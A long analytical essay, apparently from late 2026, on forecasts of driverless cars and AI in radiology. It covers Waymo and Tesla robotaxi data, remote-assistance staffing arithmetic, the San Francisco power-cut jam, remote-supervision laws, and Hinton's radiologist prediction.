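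Arbib and Seba's forecast assumed a single end state, driverless taxis for nearly everyone, and gave no probability for any other. Late in 2026, Waymo and Tesla together drive perhaps 5 or 6 million driverless miles a week, less than one in 10,000 of the miles Americans drive. Arbib and Seba could reply that their ten years start with approval, which they expected around 2021, and that American states have approved driverless cars one by one and on different terms. This is a weakness in the forecast, because without a clear approval date nobody can say exactly when the ten years end.

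The companies' own timelines were no more accurate. In 2018 Waymo announced an order for up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for a million trips a day. It now provides a little over half a million a week. In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that more than a million of its robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Unlike Waymo, he expected customers' own cars to become driverless through a software update and earn money as taxis while their owners were at work. Tesla had about 1,300 robotaxis in December 2026.

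A forecasting tournament from the same period used much narrower questions. *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, by Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, describes two rounds that the Wharton business school ran with Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on prediction. Anyone could enter a probability and revise it as news came in. The 2016 round had 13 questions, four of them about self-driving vehicles, and three of those four turned out in favour of faster progress. In the second round, from July 2017 to August 2018, nearly 1,600 forecasters made nearly 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions, eight of them about self-driving vehicles.

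| Question | Crowd's early forecast | Crowd's late forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Uber settle or lose Waymo's trade-secrets case by July 2018? | Yes, about 75% | Yes, about 75% | Yes |
| Will the president sign a law exempting more driverless cars from safety standards by the end of 2017? | No, about 70% | No, near 100% | No |
| Will General Motors test in New York City by April 2018? | Yes, about 70% | Near 0% | No |
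| Will Waymo open a driverless service to the public by July 2018? | Yes, about 75% | Yes, 15% | Yes |
| How many crashes will companies report in California, January to June 2018? | Fewer than 10, up to 90% | 20 to 29, about 60% | 26 |
| Will Audi sell a car with its Level 3 system by 20 July 2018? | Near 0% | Near 0%, after a peak of 20% | No |
| How many companies will have driverless testing permits in California on 1 July 2018? | One to three, about 70% | None, about 93% | None |
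| How many copies of Baidu's open driving software will developers have made by 30 March 2018? | Split between ranges up to 3,000 | 2,001 to 3,000, near 100% | 2,001 to 3,000 |

Of the 17 questions, the crowd leaned the right way from the start on five, corrected itself before the deadline on ten, and was still wrong at the end on two. The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. Individual scores varied a good deal, with the top-ranked forecaster at 0.165 and the median at 0.401. On self-driving vehicles, the early consensus was optimistic on six of the eight questions and later shifted towards pessimism on five of those six.

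The crowd was wrong to lower its forecast on the Waymo question, and the question's wording explains much of the error. A service for members of Waymo's Early Rider Program, a group of selected volunteers, counted, and an employee could be in the car as long as nobody sat in the driver's seat. The question therefore resolved as "yes" in March 2018, with the crowd at 15%. Kapoor and colleagues found the forecasters polarised, with nearly all of them more than 80% sure of one answer or the other. The doubters cited liability and public mistrust, which are good reasons to doubt that a company will open a taxi service to everyone but weak reasons to doubt that it will give rides to volunteers. Waymo did not offer the general public in Phoenix rides without an employee aboard until October 2020.

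Only the Audi question was directly about the path to driverless cars. The organisers chose it because the industry was arguing over whether to go through Level 3, where a driver must be ready to take over, or straight to Level 4. The crowd was sceptical and proved right when Audi gave up on the system in 2020 without having sold it to anyone.

For *Automated Vehicles* (2023), Kroesen, Milakis and van Wee surveyed members of a European research network in December 2018 and asked them the same questions a year later. They asked when a fully automated car would go on sale in each expert's country. They defined this as Level 5, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions, which is more than Waymo or Tesla offers today. In the first round, the median answer of the 61 experts was 2030, with such cars making up half of new car sales by 2040 and all of them by 2055.

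Nineteen experts answered both rounds, which were a year apart. Their median year for the first sale stayed at 2030, but the median moved from 2045 to 2050 for half of new sales and from 2060 to 2070 for all new sales. The experts also estimated what percentage of automated cars people would share rather than own, choosing from 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. Their answers averaged about 42% in the first round and 41% in the second, so their views of the end state changed much less than their views of the timing. The panel was small, and its members rated their confidence about most effects of automated cars below "moderately confident". But few panels have asked both questions, and a reader who saw only the dates would think the expected end state had changed too.

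An industry forecast from 2023 predicted much less change, with Level 2+ and Level 3 cars together making up 31% of new car sales by 2035. Level 2+ is an informal name for more advanced Level 2 systems, which may let drivers take their hands off the wheel but still require them to watch the road. The forecast assumed that people would still own cars and sit behind the wheel. Its 31% figure is less useful because it combines cars whose drivers are responsible at every moment with cars whose drivers may look away, a difference that matters a great deal to insurers and to drivers who want to do other things on the way to work.

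The share of experts in McKinsey's survey who expect the mass market for private cars to move to Level 3 or higher fell from 52% in the 2023 edition to 39% in the latest, in which 49% expect it to centre on Level 2+ in 2035. These are shares of experts, not probabilities, but the drop shows that expert opinion has shifted. McKinsey suggests that high costs, scarce funding and slow technical progress explain the shift. Carmakers have been moving the same way. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, shelved its Level 3 system in 2025, and Mercedes-Benz left its own out of the updated S-Class in early 2026.

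The dates forecast in the survey slipped by one to two years on average. The experts now expect large-scale robotaxi service in 2030 instead of 2029, viable driverless trucks in 2032 instead of 2031, and city trials of Level 4 private cars in 2032 instead of 2030. The expected gap between robotaxi service and private-car trials has therefore grown from one year to two.

### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

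Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to Tech Brew (2026), and more than half a million in November. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo's cars averaged 3.90 million miles a week with only riders aboard between April and June, and had driven 271.3 million such miles since 2020.

Waymo reported that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, or 841 fewer (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,025 for human drivers, or 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports a wider gap for pedestrians and cyclists but warns that the result depends on the method. Waymo has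 to use crash statistics to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had, and the estimate changes with the roads and kinds of crash it includes.

In February, David Zipper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote that nobody knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. The evidence has since improved. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction is large, though smaller than the one Waymo reported.

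Tesla's taxi service is much smaller and growing much faster. It started in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and safety monitors aboard, and began carrying riders without monitors early in 2026. Tesla reported 380,000 miles driven without a monitor by July, with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), and 1 million by early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*).

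In the week to 18 October, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 unmonitored miles in Austin, and Musk declared that the race with Waymo there "was never a real contest". Lambert notes that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's weekly average for the spring, 406,000 miles, because Waymo publishes its figures months later. Nationally, Tesla's best week was 558,000 miles, a seventh of Waymo's average. But six weeks later Tesla's fleet was driving about 230,000 miles a day, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is about 1.6 million miles a week, nearly three times the national figure for October.

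On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether the total included miles with a monitor aboard. Judging by the other figures, most of the miles were probably driven without one. If the weekly distance rose smoothly from 558,000 miles in mid-October to 1.6 million in early December, the cars covered between 6 and 7 million miles in those weeks. Adding the first million and about 2 million for September and early October gives 9 or 10 million.

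We could learn very little about safety from Tesla's record in July. Human drivers, with 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, would have about 1.4 in 380,000 miles and none at all about a quarter of the time, so a clean record over that distance is only weak evidence that a system is safer than people. Over ten million miles, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes and cars as safe as Waymo's about seven. Tesla's crash record is now long enough for us to distinguish the two, provided that Tesla counts crashes as Waymo does and drives on similar roads.

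The Austin cars are also strong evidence against Waymo's false summit claim, if Waymo meant that nobody can get from driver assistance to driverless operation. But Tesla got there partly by doing what Waymo recommends. It runs its own driverless fleet, while the millions of people who own a Tesla still have to watch the road. It began with a small zone and safety monitors, then widened the zone in steps, from about 272 square miles early in the year to 443 in November and 689 in December, though enthusiasts have found that the cars do not accept rides everywhere inside it. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, carries riders only in Austin and Dallas, with Miami to follow on 10 December.

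Waymo's approach has also run into trouble on freeways. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that on 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

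California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, for both testing and rides. It cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban stays until Waymo shows that its cars can recognise and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but it paused freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five of Waymo's 13 operating areas where these rides had been available: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

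The ban is consistent with the safety figures, which average over all kinds of driving, most of it on city streets. But it weakens Waymo's argument about maps and sensors, because the maps are supposed to free the computer to notice changes such as a closed lane. It also complicates forecasts that assume a driverless service only grows, since a regulator can shrink Waymo's service area overnight. In a car with a driver, the driver would usually have corrected the same software error by turning the wheel, which is one reason driver assistance spreads so easily.

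### Rivals, or different markets

Equipment costs suggest that driver assistance and driverless cars could both last, though forecasters often write as if one must win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensors and computers for driverless operation add $20,000 to the cost of a car that lasts five years. A taxi that covers 50,000 miles a year spreads this over 250,000 miles, or 8 cents a mile. A private car that covers 12,000 miles a year spreads it over 60,000 miles, or 33 cents a mile. The taxi operator also saves a driver's wages, while the private owner saves only her own attention. Driverless equipment can therefore be worth buying for taxis years before it is worth buying for a family car, and McKinsey's experts expect taxis to come first.

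On this view, private cars end up with a human driver helped by an automated assistant. Taxis end up remotely supervised, with people in a control centre advising cars that get stuck, or eventually become fully autonomous. The two markets overlap little as long as driverless taxis mainly replace taxis with drivers. RethinkX expected driverless taxis to replace car ownership as well, but the research that Kroesen and colleagues cite suggests that this is harder than simulations imply. People tend to prefer owning an automated car to sharing one because owning may cost less overall, they dislike sharing, and cars have personal meaning for them.

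The two could still become rivals. Tesla's cameras are cheap enough to put in every car, so if its software became safe without supervision everywhere, the calculation above would no longer favour taxis. An owner who could sleep on the way home would have little reason to call a Waymo. According to Kothari, Musk's pay package has targets for both outcomes, a million robotaxis and 10 million subscriptions to the supervised system.

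A forecaster should give each market its own path weights. Suppose taxis account for 5% of all miles in 2035 and private cars for the rest. She gives a 90% chance that the taxis are driverless, but only a 15% chance that private cars drive unsupervised, in which case they do so for 40% of private miles. If the two outcomes are independent, the expected driverless share of all miles is about 10%, but about 99% of the variance comes from private cars. An official planning roads or fuel taxes should therefore spend most of her effort on the forecast for private cars, while the taxi drivers' union should focus on whether and how soon taxis become driverless.

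### Signposts

The clearest evidence for driverless private cars would be a company that sells ordinary buyers the right to stop watching the road and pays when the car crashes. Accepting liability matters more than the product's name, since a company that pays for crashes has presumably studied its own data closely. If this happened well before 2032, outside a few mapped cities, it would justify putting much more weight on driverless private cars. A revival of Level 3 at ordinary prices would be weaker evidence for the same outcome.

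Tesla could settle part of the argument by publishing its robotaxis' injury crashes in the same form as Waymo. A rate of about seven per 10 million miles would suggest that cameras are enough, at least in Austin and Dallas, while a rate of about 38 would suggest that Waymo was right to insist on more sensors. If Tesla instead added lidar, that would also suggest Waymo was right, and we would know sooner than from crash data.

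The time a company takes to go from its first test in a new city to rides without a monitor indicates how well its system generalizes. Most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser than elsewhere, so a quick launch in another warm Texan suburb would be weak evidence. A winter of unmonitored service in a snowy city would be stronger evidence, for either company. Permission in California would show that a stricter regulator had looked at the evidence.

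The May recall did not fix Waymo's problem with construction zones. A third round of incursions after California lifts the freeway ban would suggest that Waymo's service will stay on city streets for a long time, leaving longer trips to private cars and their drivers.

Car ownership is the slowest indicator to change, but it bears most directly on RethinkX's claim. Phoenix has had driverless rides open to the public since 2020. If households there start giving up their second cars faster than households in similar cities without Waymo, taxis are competing with ownership. Otherwise, the two end states are likely to continue to coexist.

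## Robotaxi remote assistance: how many vehicles one person can look after

Nobody sits at the wheel of a Waymo or an unmonitored Tesla robotaxi, but people in control rooms still supervise remotely, responding when the cars request help. This arrangement may be temporary. Waymo expects its cars to request help less and less often, and if that continued long enough, the control rooms would no longer need staff. Remote supervision could also last, because a company with one helper for dozens of cars may gain little by removing the helper, and some laws forbid doing so.

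A car that can always pull over safely doesn't need a person to avoid a crash, but it may still need one to complete the trip. When companies call their cars fully autonomous, they mean that the cars can avoid a crash without a person's help. Job forecasts need to consider whether the cars can also complete their trips without it.

Much of the public evidence comes from Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts. On 3 February 2026 he wrote to seven companies to ask how their remote assistance works, who provides it and how often their cars need it. All seven replied, but none disclosed how often its cars need help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

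### What happens when a car asks

*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares remote assistance to the help dispatchers give truck drivers, because the vehicle takes advice but still drives itself.

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, gave Markey a more detailed account. When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question, sometimes even when it could confidently continue on its own. Software routes it to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent looks at the scene and answers, or suggests a path around an obstacle, usually within seconds. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent replies. The car checks any answer against current conditions and can reject it or wait. In one example, a car let a cyclist pass before taking the suggested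 path. After answering, the agent returns to a pool and takes a question from another car.

Some remote assistance work has little to do with driving. Agents check whether a car is empty or clean, and a separate American team deals with collisions, the police and towing. When remote help fails, somebody has to go to the car. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that its cars stay put then and that it may send nearby staff.

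### Advice, creeping forward and remote driving

The companies differ in what a distant person may do to a car that is stuck.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Robotaxis | Robotaxis | Trucks |
| Usual help | Answers and suggested paths | Advice, a new path or destination, short nudges forwards or backwards | Advice only |
| Most direct intervention | Prompt to creep forward at 2 mph | Remote driving at up to 10 mph | None |
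| Where the helpers work | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto | Coppell (Texas) and Pittsburgh |
| Helpers on duty | About 70 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

If a Waymo car has stopped in or beside a fast lane, a trained agent can prompt it to move a short distance onto the shoulder, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the prompt outside training. Tesla's staff can take direct control of a stationary car, but only after everything else has failed. The car then has a human driver, as Starsky's trucks did on local streets. Tesla allows this so that staff can move a badly placed car at once instead of waiting for a field crew.

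Remote driving is more sensitive to delay than remote advice. Markey's office cited research finding that a 300-millisecond lag could make remote driving dangerous, and noted that nobody has established a similar limit for advice. The companies' average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's median was 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, and Markey's office treated the gap as a reason to worry about agents in the Philippines. But an extra tenth of a second matters little when an answer takes several seconds, and the car does not rely on agents to avoid collisions.

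Senator Markey's other criticisms are stronger. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence. Waymo replied that they learn American road rules, take random drug tests and leave the hardest cases to colleagues in the United States. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it wrong information. A car can check whether a suggested path would hit a cyclist, but it is presumably much worse at checking the answer to a question it asked because it was unsure.

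### Forty-three cars per agent

In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time, a fleet of 3,000 cars and over four million miles a week. That is about 43 cars per agent. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so the fleet drives about 340 miles per agent-hour.

The figure of 43 cars per agent includes cars that are charging or waiting in a depot. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If the cars average 15 mph, about 1,600 of them are on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. At 20 mph, there are 17 per agent.

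Comparisons with China depend on which cars are counted. According to a newsletter republished by Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, and later loosened the rule. The robotaxi company Pony.ai told investors in early 2025 that it had reached 20 vehicles per operator and was aiming for 30 by the end of the year. The newsletter concluded that Waymo, with 43 vehicles per operator, was well ahead. But if Pony.ai counts only cars on the road, its ratio is about the same as Waymo's 17 to 23. Pony.ai also had fewer than 1,000 cars at the time, and a small fleet needs more operators per car.

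Waymo's figures of 70 agents and four million miles a week aren't enough to work out how often its cars ask for help. If agents are busy half of the time and each question takes 30 seconds, they answer 4,200 questions an hour, or one for every 6 miles driven. If they are busy a tenth of the time and each question takes a minute, they answer 420 an hour, or one for every 57 miles.

McNamara wrote that the rate of requests per mile had fallen materially, but he gave no numbers, saying competitors would learn from them. He also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of the software, since cars resolve most of them alone. This is a fair objection, but Markey had also asked how often human input changes what the vehicle does. That figure would avoid the problem, and Waymo withheld it too. Motional came closest to an answer, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted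 for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The company has evidently solved one kind of problem, but the smaller share doesn't show whether its total number of remote interactions fell.

### Why the ratio is worth forecasting

Robotaxi forecasts usually give the number of cars, such as the IEA's range of 700,000 to 3 million in 2035. To estimate the number of remote assistance jobs, we also need to know how many cars one person can look after. As in trucking, staffing one post around the clock takes about 4.2 full-time people.

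| Fleet cars per agent on duty | Jobs with 700,000 robotaxis | Jobs with 3 million robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 147,000 | 630,000 |
| 43 | 68,000 | 293,000 |
| 400 | 7,000 | 32,000 |

The answer varies by a factor of about four across plausible fleet sizes, and by a factor of 20 across the ratios in the table.

Remote agents are only part of the workforce. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, who combined observations of robotaxi services with 27 expert interviews. In their models, replacing ordinary taxis with robotaxis removed 57% to 76% of frontline jobs. Driving Waymo's four million weekly miles at 15 mph would take about 6,700 full-time drivers. Staffing 70 remote-assistance posts takes about 300 people, or 4% as many. If the models are roughly right, most of the remaining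 jobs are therefore for cleaners, mechanics and field crews, who have to be near the cars.

The number of cars per agent also affects the price of a ride, but less and less as it rises. Suppose an agent costs $40 an hour and cars on the road average 15 mph. Remote help then costs 89 cents a mile with three cars per agent, 12 cents with 23, and under 3 cents with 100. The first increase saves 77 cents a mile and the second saves 9. A company at Waymo's level therefore has much less to gain from removing its remaining agents, and it would still want staff to talk to the police and arrange towing. Remote supervision could plausibly last for decades, even if the software keeps improving.

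### A queue of cars

Control rooms work much like call centres, and the same arithmetic gives the staff they need:

$$\text{staff}=\frac{V\times r\times m}{60}+\text{reserve}$$

Here $V$ is the number of cars on the road, $r$ is the number of questions each car raises per hour that an agent has to answer, and $m$ is the number of minutes each answer takes. The first term is the average number of busy agents. The reserve is needed because questions arrive irregularly, and the queue would keep growing with only the average number of agents.

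Suppose each car needs one answer an hour and each answer takes a minute. Erlang C, a standard call-centre formula, gives the smallest staff needed so that fewer than one question in 20 has to wait.

| Cars on the road | Agents busy on average | Agents needed | Cars per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| 600 | 10 | 17 | 35 |
| 6,000 | 100 | 119 | 50 |

The ratio more than triples across the three rows even though the cars are equally good, because irregularities partly cancel out in a large fleet. A rising ratio is therefore weak evidence of better software unless the fleet has stayed about the same size. In this example, growth alone cannot raise the ratio above 60 cars per agent, which is the ratio with no reserve. A forecaster who expects 400 has to explain how the agents' work per car will fall almost sevenfold, through less frequent questions or quicker answers.

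The formula assumes that cars ask independently of one another. On ordinary days this is roughly true.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote agent to confirm that they may go. For five hours this caused no notable trouble. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars were left waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

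The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and in over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Waymo noted that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area, so it seems to have counted stops as cars. SFCTA also reported at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve.

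*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. The hotline had also run out of staff, a problem the city had already encountered in June 2025.

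The middle row of the last table shows how such a jam can build up. Suppose 600 cars suddenly need help five times an hour instead of once. If all of them kept driving, they would send 3,000 requests an hour, but 17 agents can handle only 1,020. A waiting car sends no further requests, so the queue stops growing once the cars still moving send just 1,020 an hour. By then 204 cars are driving and 396 are standing still, and each request takes about 23 minutes to clear. Preventing this by staffing alone would take more than 60 agents, and few companies would pay for so many on an ordinary day.

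Waymo instead chose to reduce the number of questions its cars ask. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask less about dark signals. A sudden rise in these requests triggers an alert. The confirmation checks dated from Waymo's early deployment, when its fleet was smaller. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors its staff's workload and offers fewer robotaxis when they are too busy, which reduces $V$.

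Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The two are linked, though, because the software determines how often cars ask for help. Writing for Stanford CIS, Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Agents may then have to free cars in a particular order, so answers take longer when agents have the most requests to handle. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that regulators should control how companies use remote help.

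In its January filing, Waymo wrote that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its new rules. In February San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, although it had published its worldwide figures two weeks earlier. Those figures would not have shown whether Waymo had enough agents for an outage. If all 70 agents had been free to help San Francisco, each would have had at most 12 cars, which is a generous ratio on an ordinary day.

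### Laws that require a person

A law can require remote supervision even if the software no longer needs it. Germany's 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act allows driverless cars in approved areas only if a human "technical supervisor" can switch the car off and approve manoeuvres remotely. A car that cannot continue without breaking traffic rules stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor, and it must refuse any instruction that would endanger someone. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly, and the act sets no limit on the number of cars per person, leaving that to companies and the authorities that approve their services. Full autonomy, with no human supervisor, would require a change in German law.

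Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a licensed company to oversee any journey a car makes with nobody aboard who is responsible for it. The act leaves much of the detail to regulations, so ministers could demand a person for every few cars or accept a mostly automated control room. A forecaster would give full autonomy more weight in Britain than in Germany, but she would need to read the regulations first.

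The United States had no federal standard for remote assistance when Markey's office published its findings. He asked the road safety agency, NHTSA, to investigate, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported, and he promised a bill. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the bill would cover where helpers work, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting. The reporting would help forecasters most if it included how often cars need an answer, which is the missing $r$ in the formula.

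Other proposals deal with parts of the problem. *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) describes a bill from Representative Kevin Mullin that would set national standards to keep driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews. The proposal that comes closest to fixing the ratio is a revised bill in Washington, DC, dated 9 November, which would let the city's taxi regulator set the number of vehicles per remote operator, limit operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*).

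Rules about location affect the ratio less directly. Markey wrote in February that only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States. A federal bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require the same of remote assistants, dispatchers and remote drivers for driverless trucks, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). A national rule still lets one control room serve the whole country. Under the assumptions above, ten cities with 60 cars each would need 40 agents on duty if each city required its own control room, and 17 if they shared one.

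## Medical imaging: the forecast that radiologists would be replaced

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that the other AI researchers on stage did not object.

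Unlike most forecasts about trucks and cars, Hinton's named an occupation, set a deadline and included advice on what to do. Gans separates the prediction from the advice because they rest on different claims. The prediction was that software would read images better than radiologists. The advice also assumed that software would then do radiologists' work in their place. That follows only if reading images is most of the job, if the number of scans stays roughly constant, and if hospitals, insurers and courts allow software to make decisions without a radiologist. In effect, Hinton assumed full autonomy and gave no weight to the possibility that radiologists would use software as an assistant.

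Hinton's claim about accuracy has held up better than his claim about jobs. In September 2026, 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了*, a Chinese news report, described a system published in the journal Science as the first general-purpose imaging AI at expert level. Matching experts falls short of his forecast that AI would outperform them, but the system appeared within his ten years.

Hinton has revised the forecast twice. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as now expecting AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient".

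In June 2026 he went further in a podcast interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He had assumed all radiologists were like a former student of his, who read scans all day and never talked to patients, and had overlooked that cheaper readings would lead doctors to order more scans. He still thinks AI will eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones, but he said he did not know whether there would be more radiologists or fewer.

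### Radiologists in 2026

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of practising radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay rose 9% in a year, to $571,000 in 2025. In March 2026 a specialist job board listed about 4,333 vacancies, which took 130 days to fill on average. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has expanded its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

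These figures show that Hinton's deadline was wrong, but they don't fully settle whether his advice was. American radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so a student who ignored him in 2016 has only just started a career that may last into the 2050s. She has done well so far, but the rest of her career depends on which end state prevails.

### Assistants, sorters and software that reports alone

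Most imaging AI helps a radiologist who still reads every scan. Vara, a Berlin company that makes software for breast screening, traces this approach to the early 2000s, when programs marked suspicious regions but raised too many false alarms. Current programs also rate how suspicious a finding is. Others assist by drafting reports, as Aidoc's First Read does for chest X-rays. In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave First Read "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but doesn't permit sale (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026).

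In Europe, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, an X-ray used to check women without symptoms for breast cancer. AI can replace the second reader while a doctor remains responsible for every patient. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a British trial that is testing this with 700,000 women at 30 sites.

Other software sorts scans by risk or urgency. Some tools only reorder the queue, such as the one for abdominal and pelvic scans described in Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026). This saves no readings, but urgent patients wait less. Sorting can also determine how many people read each scan, which saves readings. In the most automated cases, the software clears some scans without a radiologist seeing them.

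### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on sorting comes from a Swedish trial that Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in The Lancet in 2026 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI software rated each mammogram, sent it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious spots for them.

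The main measure was interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The trial had to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the result met this requirement, but the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

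Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings, as ecancer reported in January 2026.

The published rates imply that radiologists found roughly 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without it. They also imply that about 82 interval cancers turned up later with AI and 93 without. Radiologists with AI found some 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer turned up later, so most of the extra cancers would have stayed hidden for at least two years without AI. Some of the women with these cancers gained an earlier diagnosis of a dangerous tumour, while others may have had treatment for one that would never have harmed them. Longer follow-up can show how many women were in each group.

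At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial supports using AI as an assistant but does not show how the software would have done alone.

### Products that decide without a doctor

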